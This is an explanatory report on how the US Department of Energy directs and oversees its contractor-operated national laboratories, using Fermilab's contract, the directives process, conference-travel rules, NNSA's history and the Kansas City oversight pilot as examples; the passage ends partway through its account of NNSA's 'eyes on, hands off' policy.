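# Government direction and operator autonomy in the oversight of US Department of Energy laboratories

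## How does the government own a laboratory that a contractor runs?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, which maintain the country's nuclear weapons, run particle accelerators and supercomputers for tens of thousands of visiting scientists, and do research on energy and radioactive waste. Federal employees run one of them. At the other 16, the government owns the site and equipment, while a contractor employs the staff and manages the work. The contractor is called the laboratory's operator and may be a university, a company, a nonprofit or a joint venture. The agency that owns, funds and directs the laboratory is called its sponsor.

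The operator's staff generally know more about the work than the officials who oversee it. Officials often learn that an experiment is failing, or that a deadline was never realistic, only when the staff tell them. The government's formal powers as owner are broad, and most of them appear in published contracts and regulations, but reviewers have argued for decades about whether officials can use them well.

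### The arrangement and where it came from

The model dates from the Second World War. For the Manhattan Project, the program to build an atomic bomb, the government needed physicists, chemists and engineers who worked for universities and industrial firms, and it hired the institutions instead of putting everyone on the federal payroll. The University of California, for instance, ran Los Alamos. Congress kept the model after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 formalized the operators' contract and created the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of DOE, as the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories recounts in its *Executive Report* (2015). Congress had ordered that review, and the nine commissioners visited all 17 laboratories.

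Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) is the general term for this arrangement, and it covers factories as well as laboratories. The term federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is narrower and refers to a research body with a special long-term relationship to a government sponsor. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general purchasing rules, sets the terms of that relationship. An FFRDC gets access to government data and facilities that ordinary suppliers do not. In return, it must act in the public interest, be free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. DOE hires the operator under a long-term management and operating (M&O) contract and reimburses its costs.

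Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, is a convenient example because its contract is public and a new operator took over in January 2025. The Department of Energy's *Prime Contract No. 89243024CSC000002* (2025) describes Fermilab as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) under Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and the agreement as a management and operating (M&O) contract under subpart 17.6. The Department of Energy's *Section C* of the contract for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gives that laboratory the same status. Fermilab makes no weapons, so its contract shows the basic structure that laboratory contracts share, but not the heavier security requirements at a place like Los Alamos.

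The commission gave three reasons for using contractors instead of employing the scientists directly: operators bring an exceptionally skilled workforce, they can move people to new fields faster than an agency can, and they bring in good management practice from outside. It found that research at the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the one laboratory run by federal employees, was less consistent than at the best of the others, and it suggested that DOE study converting it to contractor operation. That comparison is weak evidence because about 90 percent of the laboratory's money went to outside recipients or to program management, so it differed from the others in much more than who employed the staff.

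### Who is who

The Secretary of Energy heads the department and, with the Deputy Secretary, approves its binding orders. Below them, program offices each act as steward of one or more laboratories. The Office of Science has the most. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has the three weapons laboratories, which are also the three largest. Congress created NNSA in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000 as a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE. The NNSA Administrator may set separate policies for the agency unless the Secretary disapproves them. The Office of Environmental Management cleans up the waste that weapons production left behind.

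| Steward (fiscal year 2014) | Laboratories | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia | about 26,000 |
| Office of Science | Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC, Thomas Jefferson | about 23,000 |
| Office of Nuclear Energy | Idaho | 3,700 |
| Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy | National Renewable Energy Laboratory | 1,700 |
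| Office of Fossil Energy | National Energy Technology Laboratory | 1,380 |
| Office of Environmental Management | Savannah River | 800 |

The staff figures come from the commission, which put the laboratories' combined budget for that year at $14.3 billion, with $11.7 billion from DOE and the rest from other agencies and partners. Laboratories ranged from Ames, with 280 people and $53 million, to Sandia, with 11,000 people and $2.75 billion. Across the department as a whole, defense programs, which include NNSA and about 85 percent of environmental clean-up, received $18.7 billion of the $29.6 billion that Congress gave DOE for fiscal year 2016, according to the Department of Energy's *Corporate Overview Appendices* (2016). These totals are a decade old. A newer figure, for Fermilab alone, is the estimated $531 million a year on which DOE and the operator calculated the fee in the current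 contract. Fermilab's budget in 2014 was $430 million.

A field office, the Fermi Site Office in Batavia, Illinois, represents the government at Fermilab. Its manager leads day-to-day oversight, but the contracting officer, who signs for the United States, holds the legal power. Under clause H.39 of Fermilab's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract*, which contains the August 2026 text of the contract's special terms, only the contracting officer may waive a requirement, change a term or accept work that falls short. A program manager in Washington therefore cannot change the operator's obligations under the contract by telephoning the laboratory with an instruction.

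The contractor's side consists of a laboratory director, the operator and the operator's parent organizations. The operator must be a separate company that exists only to run the laboratory. At Fermilab it is Fermi Forward Discovery Group, LLC. Such a company has few assets of its own, so its parent organizations must guarantee its performance (clause H.19). The contract also names the president of the University of Chicago as the senior person above the company whom the government may contact about problems (H.20). The commission argued that DOE's contracts secured good laboratory managers but did little to engage the parent organizations, which could push for improvement if DOE valued their involvement. The Fermilab terms support this criticism in one respect, because DOE reimburses board members' travel to meetings but not the salaries of those who work for the parents.

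### "What" and "how"

In the standard account, which the commission put in the same words, the government decides what the laboratories should do and the operator decides how. DOE sets strategic and program direction, and the operator works out how to meet the scientific and technical challenges. The commissioners distinguished this direction from management. The Fermilab contract divides responsibility the same way, making the operator responsible for "determining the specific methods for accomplishing the work effort."

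A small change to that contract shows how hard it is to separate the "what" from the "how". Until early 2025, the work statement required the operator to encourage a diverse group of faculty and students to take part in laboratory programs. The change table in the Department of Energy's *Modification No. 009* (2025) shows that this sentence was removed after an Office of Science memorandum of January 23, 2025, along with a clause that had required a diversity plan. Choosing whom to recruit for a student program can be defended as part of the "what", because it carries out the policy of an elected government, or as part of the "how", because the operator is there to know how to build a scientific workforce. The original requirement and its removal were equally federal instructions on recruitment.

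DOE's rule for writing its orders, the *Departmental Directives Program* (2024), also allows exceptions. Drafters should state goals and refrain from prescribing methods "to the greatest extent possible," but they may prescribe methods for high-risk functions such as safety and security, and where the department wants consistency, as in financial reporting and information technology. These exceptions cover much of what a laboratory does outside the research itself. There is reason to prescribe methods for work with plutonium, because how people handle it is a large part of what the public cares about.

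The operator also helps decide what work the laboratory does. Under clause H.34 of the Fermilab contract, DOE must keep the operator informed of its goals, and the operator then proposes new objectives and areas of research, including ones it judges the department to be neglecting. DOE chooses among the proposals and fits them to its budget. Much of the work DOE selects therefore starts as an idea from the experts who will carry it out.

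### The sponsor's powers

Ownership of the site matters most because it lets DOE replace the operator. Under clause H.1 of the Fermilab contract, DOE furnishes the land, buildings and equipment for the operator's use. After conferring with the operator, DOE may also let in other agencies or users if this does not unreasonably interfere with the work. The staff also stay with the site when the operator changes. Clause H.38 required the incoming operator to offer a job to every employee in good standing, funds permitting, except the most senior managers, whom it could choose whether to keep. The contract provided for the whole workforce to transfer without a break in service, and DOE agreed to reimburse up to $5,537,375 of the cost of the changeover.

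Work authorization is the power officials use most routinely. At Fermilab, the operator may do only the direct work that DOE has authorized. Clause H.34 sets a yearly cycle. Early in the calendar year, DOE sends the operator the laboratory's figures from the President's budget, with guidance. By April 1, the operator submits a work program and cost estimates for the next two fiscal years. Soon after the fiscal year begins on October 1, DOE issues work authorizations and an approved funding program, which may cap spending on individual pieces of work as well as on the whole. The operator must report in writing as soon as it expects to overrun a cap. DOE can revise the authorizations during the year after consulting the operator, and a separate clause lets it order changes on its own authority. The operator may alter an agreed program when the science calls for it, as long as the change is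 not major, and it promises best efforts instead of fixed results.

Reimbursement gives DOE a second way to control spending. The government pays only costs that the contract and the purchasing rules allow. Clause H.5 lists some items that need the contracting officer's approval, including leases of land or buildings and the net costs of the Fermilab swimming pool.

DOE also sets the rules of conduct on site by writing its directives (policies, orders and similar documents) into the contract. It can add a directive to an M&O contract without the operator's consent, though the Secretary's signature alone does not make a directive binding on the operator. DOE's power to add directives comes from *Laws, regulations, and DOE directives* (2000), a clause in the Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation (DEAR), DOE's supplement to the FAR. A companion rule, *Contract clause*, requires contracting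 officers to include this clause in their M&O contracts.

DOE influences senior appointments but does not make them. A standard clause (DEAR 952.215-70) lists the key personnel, and the operator needs the contracting officer's approval before replacing any of them. Under the Fermilab contract, the operator could also forfeit up to $300,000 of its fee each time it removed, replaced or diverted a key person in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. DOE also approves key personnel's pay at the start of the contract and whenever someone new takes one of the posts. The base salary DOE reimburses for the top official is the ceiling for everyone below, including bonuses.

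The main clauses on audit and access are DEAR 970.5232-3, which covers accounts, records and inspection, and DEAR 970.5204-3, which covers who owns the records and who may see them. The government owns most records that the operator creates in the course of the work. The Department of Energy's *Records Management Program* (2026) requires the operator to open them for audits, inspections, litigation and investigations. The order does not cover the operator's own corporate records, such as those of its governance. Officials can therefore demand almost any document about the laboratory's work, but they have to know what to ask for. They depend for much of their routine knowledge on the contractor assurance system, which the operator itself uses to find and report problems. Clause H.3 allows them to increase their oversight if they judge that this system is not working.

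Under the DEAR clause on safety in work planning (970.5223-1), the contracting officer may issue a stop-work order for all or part of the work if the operator fails to fix a breach of safety or environmental requirements, or if its conduct causes substantial harm or imminent danger. The operator gets no extra time or fee for the interruption. For urgent concerns that do not justify stopping work, the contracting officer can issue temporary written instructions on health, safety or the environment, which do not have to go through the process for directives.

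Congress has given DOE power to fine operators as well. Section 234A of the Atomic Energy Act covers breaches of nuclear safety rules, and Part 820 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedure. Section 234B covers breaches of classified information security, and *DOE O 205.1B*, an older Department of Energy cyber security order, refers to Part 824 for those cases. For nonprofit operators, Congress limited a year's nuclear safety penalties to the fees they earned under the contract that year, so a university that runs a laboratory for a small fee faces only small nuclear safety fines.

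The fee itself is the operator's payment on top of its costs. Fermilab's operator can earn at most $5,147,000 in a full year, just under 1 percent of the estimated costs on which the fee rests. None of that sum is guaranteed. DOE grades the operator each year against a performance plan, and clause H.14 shows who has the last word on it. The two sides are supposed to agree on the goals in advance. If they cannot, the contracting officer may set reasonable goals alone after ten days' written notice, and may also take into account matters that the plan never mentioned. Clause H.15 ties another sum to the fee. For several kinds of liability, including some for lost or damaged government property, the operator owes at most 1.25 times the year's maximum fee, or about $6.4 million. The government carries the rest of the risk. (The commission doubted that incentive fees achieve much and recommended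 a fixed fee.)

Terms added to the Fermilab contract in July 2026 extend DOE's control to what the laboratory makes under the Genesis Mission, a DOE program whose milestones include building AI models. The laboratory needs DOE's written approval to give non-public data from that work to an entity controlled by a "foreign country of concern." For two years after the work ends, the same rule applies to entities controlled by any foreign government. The terms also cover how rights in models are allocated, including rights in their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). DOE may screen the people who take part, and no one can appeal its decision.

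DOE can also take away some or all of the operator's work. Clause H.6 lets DOE remove activities from the contract and hire someone else directly to do them, chiefly to give work to small businesses. It also lets DOE take over any of the operator's subcontracts. If such changes alter the laboratory's budget by 10 percent or more in a year, they count as material, and DOE and the operator may renegotiate the fee. The present contract runs to December 31, 2029, when DOE can extend it or let it lapse and choose another operator.

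DOE can end a contract before that date. The Department of Energy's *Section I* of the contract for Ames Laboratory lists FAR 52.249-6, the standard termination clause for cost-reimbursing contracts, which lets the government end a contract if the operator defaults or if termination is in the government's interest. Dismissal replaces the company, and perhaps the director and a few deputies, but the people who understand the accelerator stay. The new operator therefore starts with the same advantage in knowledge over the sponsor that the old one had.

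### One directive, from headquarters to the laboratory

On August 5, 2026, the Deputy Secretary signed DOE Order 243.1D, on records management. This routine subject is typical of what fills an operator's contract.

An order starts with the headquarters office responsible for the subject, here the Office of the Chief Information Officer. Under the Department of Energy's rules for directives, the head of that office sends the Directives Review Board a memorandum explaining why the order is needed. Six organizations have seats on the board: NNSA, the Office of Science, Environmental Management, the safety and security office, the general counsel and the office of the Under Secretary for Infrastructure. A representative of the laboratory directors may attend as an adviser. Once the board agrees, the office drafts the text and other parts of the department comment on it. If an objection remains,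 each side writes a short paper and the Deputy Secretary decides.

The first attachment, the contractor requirements document, is the part that matters to an operator. In the records order, it runs to a few pages. The operator must name one person as its contact for records, keep inventories of designated record systems, destroy federal records only on approved schedules, and make sure that departing employees hand over their records. It must preserve a chat message, including an exchange with an AI assistant, if that message is the only evidence of a decision and no other record system holds it. The document also contains many exemptions. For example, operators need not digitize old files unless DOE directs and funds the work, or report training statistics unless DOE asks in writing.

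At this point the order binds federal staff only. To bind an operator, the contracting officer has to add it to List B, the list of directives in the contract. (List A, the list of laws, is for information only, and operators must still obey applicable laws that are left off it.) Under the directives clause, the contracting officer first notifies the operator, which has 30 days to describe the likely effect on cost, schedule and technical work and to identify any conflict with the rest of the contract. The contracting officer then decides, and must tell the operator at least 30 days before the change takes effect. The operator can object and seek an adjustment of cost or schedule, but it cannot refuse the change. Contracting officers should add the document unaltered as far as possible, even though sites are supposed to be able to tailor requirements to their risks under DOE's principles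 for drafting directives.

Fermilab lists Order 243.1D as effective from August 18, 2026, thirteen days after the signature. The notice periods in the clause take longer than thirteen days, so the operator had probably seen the text earlier or agreed to skip the wait, which would make sense for an order that lightened its duties. The same contract modification added 25 other directives and removed eight, as part of the department's effort to cut rules that year. Even when headquarters cancels an order, the requirements that an operator has already accepted stay in force until the contract is amended.

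In the last step, the laboratory turns the requirements into its own procedures. Berkeley Lab's *Crosswalk of IT and Cyber Directives and Contract Clauses*, for example, lists the information technology directives in the contract, with the date each took effect and a link to an account of how the laboratory carries it out. A physicist there is more likely to encounter a DOE order through a laboratory policy or a form filled in on the last day of work than to read the order itself.

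If Fermilab's managers thought the inventories of record systems were a waste of time, they could ask for an exemption, which releases a site from a requirement, or an equivalency, which lets it reach the same goal by another method. Under the directives rules, the request must identify the requirement, justify the departure, confirm that it breaks no law and describe any measures needed to protect workers, the public and the environment. The office that wrote the order has 15 working days to give advice, but the head of the site's program office, which for Fermilab is the Office of Science, makes the decision. Program heads may grant an exemption only if it leaves the order's main purpose intact, and they may not excuse their own organizations from orders they issued.

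Clause H.17 of the Fermilab contract also lets the laboratory director propose an alternative procedure, standard or system of oversight to the contracting officer at any time. The director must include a signed assurance that the alternative meets the objectives of the original requirement. Within 60 days, the contracting officer must approve the proposal, approve it with conditions, refuse it, or set a decision date no more than 60 days later. If an approved alternative proves unsatisfactory, the contracting officer can order corrections and restore the original requirement.

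Neither procedure would free Fermilab from the Federal Records Act, because an operator can negotiate over DOE's directives but not over statutes. When a directive concerns nuclear safety, an exemption or equivalency also needs the agreement of the central technical authority, the official responsible for nuclear safety requirements across the program offices' sites.

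## Why did oversight turn into approval of individual transactions?

An operator needs DOE's permission to depart from a directive, and it also needs permission for many ordinary activities that follow every rule. Reviewers call this transactional oversight, in which officials control the laboratory by approving or checking individual actions, such as a trip, a purchase or a transfer between budget lines. When officials oversee results instead, they agree with the operator on what the laboratory should achieve, leave individual actions to its managers and judge the outcome, with audits to catch abuse. DOE oversees results when it grades Fermilab's operator each year, and it oversees transactions when the contracting officer approves the net costs of the swimming pool.

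### A trip to a conference

DOE's rules on conference travel in the early 2010s are a well-documented case of transactional oversight. They began with government-wide spending limits, not a failure at a laboratory. A November 2011 executive order directed all agencies to spend less on travel and similar items. In 2012 the White House budget office added limits on conferences, partly because of a scandal over a 2010 General Services Administration conference. DOE's Deputy Secretary passed the limits on by letter. Because DOE had no order on conferences, the new rules did not go through its review process for directives.

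The 2015 laboratory commission described the consequences for conference travel in a technical volume (Department of Energy, 2015). Before a physicist at Argonne could present a paper at a conference, the laboratory had to obtain approvals from the local federal office and several offices in Washington. If DOE's travel costs for the whole conference exceeded $100,000, the Deputy Secretary had to approve, and above $500,000 the Secretary had to grant a waiver. Because these thresholds applied to the department's total, a cheap trip could need the Deputy Secretary's approval if many colleagues from other laboratories were going to the same meeting. When approval came late, the laboratory paid more for registration, travel and lodging. Some researchers turned down speaking invitations or did not submit papers because they could not count on being allowed to go.

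The commissioners heard this complaint at every laboratory they visited, but the attendance figures are mixed. Among the six laboratories that supplied figures for 2009 and 2014, attendance rose at three, including Argonne (from 1,969 to 3,541), and fell at three, including Savannah River (from 900 to 567). Research budgets also changed in those years, and GAO could not separate the policy's effect on the weapons laboratories from that of automatic budget cuts. The figures also leave out people who never applied. Laboratory staff said that each request took more work than before, which could be true even where attendance rose. DOE loosened the rules in August 2015.

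Congress requires a similar check on some of the research itself. Laboratory directors may spend part of their budgets on projects their own scientists propose, but DOE must review every one. In the commission's *Interim Report*, Cohon, Glauthier and colleagues (2015) counted 1,662 such projects in fiscal year 2014 and asked whether periodic audits or reviewing a sample would be enough.

### From one failure to a rule for everyone

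Reviewers trace most of these controls to a cycle that starts with an accident or security breach at one site. Congress, auditors and the press blame the department, and headquarters responds by imposing a requirement on all the laboratories, including some where the same failure is very unlikely. Operators then have more rules they could violate and more reason to keep quiet about problems. When officials learn about those problems late, they trust the operator less and check its work more.

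The Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories blamed both the laboratories and DOE for the loss of trust between them. The laboratories hid some of their contacts with Congress and other agencies, were slow to report emerging problems, and quietly started programs to claim new fields of research. DOE did not trust them to report fully on technical progress, money, safety or security, so it imposed too many milestones, budget limits and instructions about how to do the work. Congress reacted to well-publicized failures by tightening its control of DOE's budget and ordering more studies, of which there had been more than 50 in four decades.

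The cycle matters more because rules seldom disappear once the alarm has passed. DOE is supposed to recertify its orders every four years. In 2015, 60 of the 87 orders that placed requirements on contractors were overdue for recertification, and some had not been reviewed since 1992. The director of the Office of Management could cancel overdue orders but rarely did. Some old safety rules had become obstacles to safety. DOE's 2006 worker safety regulation required compliance with the 2005 edition of the national electrical code. The industry then updated the code three times, so an electrician who followed the latest edition at a DOE site was technically out of compliance.

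Overseers and operators also come to treat advice as mandatory. The Department of Energy volume counts 173 technical standards, most of them voluntary, and finds that cautious overseers and operators treat such documents as the department's preferred way to comply. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that reviews safety at the weapons sites, has staff there who publish one-page weekly updates. Laboratories sometimes mistake these updates for formal recommendations and follow them to be safe. From 1995 on, the board averaged fewer than 1.5 formal recommendations a year. The Secretary accepted every one, three of them with conditions. DOE could push back when it had a technical case, as it did in one of those three. In 2010 the board objected that weapons laboratories had departed from a standard for analyzing radiation exposure. DOE answered that the standard was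 guidance and that several layers of controls protected the public at the few facilities that might exceed its threshold.

Layers of approval make the caution worse. According to the commission, people in the department said that almost anyone in the chain could say no but only the top could say yes, and that each reviewer added a margin of safety. Officials also have a personal incentive to be cautious, because one who approves a trip or experiment that ends in scandal may have to answer to Congress, while few people outside the laboratory will ever hear of a good project that an official delayed.

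DOE is exposed to this pressure because it wants the laboratories to produce weapons and science but also regulates much of their safety. After an accident, critics can accuse it of being too lenient with itself, and a new rule is the quickest way to answer them.

### The Galvin report and the creation of NNSA

Reviewers were describing the problem well before the conference rules. In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, a former chief executive of Motorola, reviewed the laboratories for the Secretary of Energy. It blamed much of their inefficiency on micromanagement by DOE and Congress, and proposed moving them from the department's direct control to a nonprofit corporation. The government did not adopt that plan. DOE did try a smaller change, which was to hand regulation of the Office of Science laboratories to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration.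 This would have ended DOE's double role at those laboratories. Both agencies took part in pilots, but new leaders at DOE dropped the idea in the early 2000s because of its cost.

By then a security scandal had changed the politics. In 1999 investigators suspected that China had obtained design information on the W88 nuclear warhead, and they focused on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, who lost his job that March. The government never proved espionage, but Lee had copied weapons files onto portable tapes. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defense information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts. A presidential advisory panel led by former senator Warren Rudman had meanwhile concluded that DOE could not reform itself and that the weapons program needed its own agency.

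Congress created NNSA that autumn. Under the new law, the Secretary was the only DOE official outside NNSA who could direct its staff or its contractors' employees in their NNSA work. Congress meant this to protect the weapons program from the department's many offices and their rules. But it was also reacting to a security failure and expected the new agency to prevent another one, so NNSA's leaders had little reason to loosen oversight.

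The Department of Energy volume reports that the number of directives with contractor requirements, which had been growing since 1995, grew faster in the 2000s after NNSA's creation. By 2015, NNSA had written 25 of the 104 in force, second only to the department's safety and security office with 31. NNSA had also issued seven policies and 12 supplemental directives for its own sites. These counts give short and long orders equal weight, but they provide no evidence that creating NNSA shielded the weapons laboratories from such requirements.

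In 2009 the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, led by former defense secretaries William Perry and James Schlesinger, concluded that NNSA had disappointed its founders and had taken up the same micromanagement it was created to end. Congress had changed which officials could give orders to the weapons laboratories, but the new officials had largely come from DOE's old defense programs, and they faced the same scrutiny from committees, inspectors and the press when something went wrong.

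### How large is the burden?

The 2015 commission collected the most complete figures, and the table gives three of them for a selection of laboratories. The commissioners counted the directives in each operator's contract as of July 2015. They took the number of federal staff at each site from an Office of Science presentation and a 2014 report by a congressional panel on the governance of the nuclear weapons program. The share of buildings and other structures that DOE classed as nuclear or radiological came from the department's property records.

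| Laboratory | Steward | Directives in contract | Federal staff at site | Nuclear or radiological facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Office of Science | 50 | 3 | 0% |
| Fermilab | Office of Science | 51 | 15 | 0% |
| Pacific Northwest | Office of Science | 72 | 34 | 10% |
| Oak Ridge | Office of Science | 70 | 40 | 17% |
| Argonne | Office of Science | 78 | 25 | 24% |
| Brookhaven | Office of Science | 85 | 27 | 12% |
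| Sandia | NNSA | 85 | 81 | 1% |
| Livermore | NNSA | 84 | 83 | 26% |
| Los Alamos | NNSA | 97 | 86 | 8% |

The weapons laboratories are much larger than the others and have by far the largest federal offices, which critics often cite as a sign of transactional oversight. Relative to its budget, however, Sandia had slightly fewer federal overseers than Fermilab, about three for every $100 million. The comparison with other agencies is less favorable to DOE. NASA had 31 people overseeing the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and the Air Force had at most two at Lincoln Laboratory. Both are federally funded research and development centers, though neither handles plutonium. DOE's regional support centers employed about 1,700 more people, 921 of them in NNSA's Albuquerque office. Many of the support center staff processed payrolls and contracts, so counting them all as overseers would exaggerate the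 total.

Outside bodies and DOE offices carried out between four and more than 300 assessments (audits and inspections) per laboratory in fiscal year 2014. These counts come from the laboratories' own lists, which included every assessment open for any part of the year. The commissioners warned that sites defined the terms differently and that the numbers were not conclusive on their own. The lists left out program offices' technical reviews and, at Livermore, more than 1,000 short inspection walks a year by federal staff. GAO and DOE's inspector general each took about a year on average to finish an assessment, and could ask for more data throughout. Other requests for data often went to every laboratory when one laboratory could have answered. The Office of Science had reduced the problem by sending all requests to its ten laboratories through a single contact.

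Congress and DOE also divide the laboratories' money into small pots, and operators often need permission to move funds between them. According to figures DOE's chief financial officer gave the commission, Congress split the single weapons appropriation for fiscal year 2014 into 70 programs, projects and activities. DOE split those into 321 reporting codes, which became 1,278 pots once the money reached the sites. Including money left from earlier years, officials were managing 2,369. At the upper levels, NNSA needed approval from Congress to move more than $5 million or 10 percent of a funding line, whichever was less, and it said that each approval took three to six months. The Office of Science had nearly as many pots, 2,120, so fragmented budgets cannot explain why its laboratories had better relations with DOE.

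The evidence on money and staff time is much thinner, and most of it comes from the laboratories that were complaining. Sandia's staff said they spent about 150 hours reviewing NNSA's proposal to replace one personnel directive with two contract clauses, which were never added to the contract. Thomas Jefferson laboratory reported that documenting and carrying out a fire protection standard took $75,000 for a consultant and two weeks of staff time. It then added a full-time employee to keep the program going. Livermore estimated that an average contract modification took "about 35 full-time equivalent employees," but did not say for how long. If it meant a full year, one modification would take more than 400 times the labor Sandia reported, so the two laboratories were probably not measuring the same thing. A security inspection cost Idaho $1.3 million, and the laboratory said its own program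 had already identified every finding.

This evidence does not establish the total cost of DOE's oversight. The Department of Energy volume says that DOE did not thoroughly assess costs and trade-offs when it wrote new requirements. It also calls the evidence that DOE's rules raise construction costs anecdotal, because federal wage law, union agreements and uncertain budgets may raise them too. A true estimate would have to subtract what the laboratories would spend on safety, accounting and security anyway, then compare the remainder with the accidents and losses that the checks prevented, and the commission did neither.

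### Was tight control a reasonable response?

There is a good case for DOE's close oversight. The failures were real, and the commissioners themselves found that laboratories concealed problems. An agency responsible for plutonium and warhead designs cannot simply wait for results, because they might include an irreversible accident or theft. DOE's rules also follow risk to some extent, as the directive counts for Ames and Los Alamos show. Some people who work under the rules value them. Staff told the commissioners that DOE's safety requirements reassured workers, and officials at Berkeley Lab said that the University of California had chosen to apply some of them to construction on its own campus.

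The commissioners were not neutral either. Two of the nine, Charles Elachi of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Wanda Austin of the Aerospace Corporation, ran federally funded research centers for other agencies and had experienced lighter oversight as operators.

This defense holds for hazardous and secret work, but not for conference travel or personnel policy. One clause in DOE contracts required vending machines that accept and dispense dollar coins. Even on safety, more rules did not clearly help. The Department of Energy volume compares injury rates at the NNSA laboratories with those in American manufacturing and construction from 2002 to 2013, and finds no significant drop as safety requirements grew after 2000. But injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, so they would reveal little about whether the rules had made a rare nuclear accident less likely. Argonne provides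 more direct evidence. Its radiation protection program failed to comply with the regulations through years of traditional oversight. It complied only after the local federal office and the operator's parent, the University of Chicago, began working on the problem together.

### Why the Office of Science did better

The commissioners interviewed four outside overseers: GAO, the inspector general, the nuclear safety board and DOE's own Office of Enterprise Assessments. All four ranked the Office of Science first and NNSA last for quality of oversight. Their agreement is stronger evidence than the laboratories' complaints, because these bodies had nothing to gain from lighter inspection.

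Some of the difference in oversight comes from the kind of work the laboratories do. Much of the research the Office of Science funds is open, so it can ask university scientists to judge how well a laboratory is doing. Secrecy limits that kind of review at the weapons laboratories, so officials have less independent evidence about results and more reason to check procedures. The nuclear safety board also reviews the weapons laboratories, and Enterprise Assessments inspects them more often. Both bodies said they could not rely on NNSA's local staff, whose training they considered incomplete, so they also did their own reviews.

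Hazard explains less of the difference in federal staffing than one might expect. DOE classed 24 percent of Argonne's facilities as nuclear or radiological and only 1 percent of Sandia's, yet Sandia had more than three times as many federal overseers. The comparison is crude because it counts a building with a little radioactive material the same as one that could endanger a town, and it ignores classified information. Still, Argonne and Oak Ridge have many nuclear facilities without federal offices as large as NNSA's.

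Management accounts for part of the rest. The commission found that leaders of the Office of Science felt responsible for the long-term health of their laboratories, while leaders elsewhere in DOE felt this less consistently. They planned each laboratory's future with its director every year, and because they oversaw ten laboratories, they could compare practices. They also reduced the number of people who could block a decision. Until 2009, the contracting officer for Oak Ridge did not report to the local federal manager. At sites with that arrangement, contracting officers had sometimes delayed project funding unnecessarily. Moving them under the manager largely solved the problem. Around 2012, the Office of Science also took away its support centers' authority over the site offices. NNSA reorganized its Albuquerque center in 2011 but left it with the power to approve decisions.

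Brookhaven and Pacific Northwest also had much better relationships with their federal offices and with headquarters in 2015 than ten years earlier, though Brookhaven's contract still had as many directives as Sandia's.

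## What happened when the weapons agency tried "eyes on, hands off"?

NNSA had tried to loosen its oversight before the commissioners' interviews. In the late 2000s it told its field offices to spend less time checking what operators did and more time monitoring the operators' contractor assurance systems. Field officials came to call this "eyes on, hands off." NNSA began to retreat from it after July 28, 2012, when three peace activists cut their way to the wall of a building that stored weapons-grade uranium.

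### The Kansas City pilot

In April 2002 DOE's under secretary proposed that the Office of Science rely on ordinary laws and national standards where it could, and review how well operators corrected their own problems instead of checking compliance rule by rule. NNSA announced a similar plan that December, but by April 2006 its administrator thought progress was too slow and decided to try the changes at one site. The fullest account of what followed is *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2014), an audit by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), for the House Armed Services Committee.

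The agency chose the Kansas City Plant in Missouri, where a Honeywell subsidiary makes electronic and other nonnuclear parts for nuclear weapons. From 2007 the operator checked its own lower-risk work, while the field office monitored the operator's systems and data and concentrated on riskier matters such as safety and security. By 2009 the plant had cut its operating requirements from 160 to 71. It replaced DOE's quality assurance order with an international standard that private manufacturers use, and it closed its fire department and relied on the city's. A joint board of federal and operator staff decided whether each new directive applied to the plant, and by 2014 it had rejected 235 of 370. The field office could also reject outside auditors' findings, though it had never done so.

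The pilot also changed how the operator earned its award fee, the part of its payment that depends on the government's rating. The field office now graded the operator on five outcomes, including whether parts arrived on schedule and met specifications. Adequate performance earned most of the fee, whereas previously the operator had to exceed expectations to earn more than 60 percent of it.

A consulting firm, J.W. Bibler & Associates, estimated in a January 2008 review that the pilot saved nearly $14 million in fiscal year 2007, about 3 percent of the plant's $434 million budget. GAO names the operator as the firm's client in one place and the field office in another, but both were running the pilot and had an interest in its success. GAO discussed the estimate with the consultant and officials but published no figure of its own. According to a field office official, nobody had analyzed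 the savings again by 2014. The pilot therefore probably saved some money in its first year, but the estimate doesn't show how much it saved over time.

About $936,000 of the savings came from not replacing eight federal employees who left the field office. In March 2008, DOE's Office of Health, Safety and Security, which inspected sites independently of NNSA, found that the field office had been too short of staff in the same fiscal year to finish a significant share of its planned security reviews. The inspectors still thought the approach could provide enough oversight in Kansas City at lower cost. They urged careful analysis before NNSA tried the approach at sites where hazards were more complex or where the operator was not yet good at finding its own faults.

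Kansas City was an easy place to try the idea. The work resembled commercial aerospace manufacturing, and the plant had no nuclear facilities and the lowest security category for nuclear material. The operator had a single corporate parent with its own management systems, and the government and the operator had built trust over decades. By contrast, Y-12, the uranium plant in Tennessee, had 33 nuclear facilities and the highest security category.

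### What officials were told to stop doing

NNSA soon extended the approach. In an October 2008 directive, NNSA (2008) called for "effective contractor self-assurance systems" and "focused Federal oversight." In February 2010 the administrator told Sandia and the Nevada Test Site to adopt similar reforms for their nonnuclear work. That year NNSA also replaced some of DOE's security directives in its operators' contracts with two of its own policies, and in February 2011 it issued a policy called "transformational governance" for all its sites.

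The 2011 policy directed officials to concentrate on riskier activities, such as security, and to rely more on the operator's own system for the rest. But in its March 2010 reform plan, DOE had promised operators flexibility in running their security programs "without excessive Federal oversight." An official who read both documents could reasonably have wondered whether the new hands-off approach applied to security.

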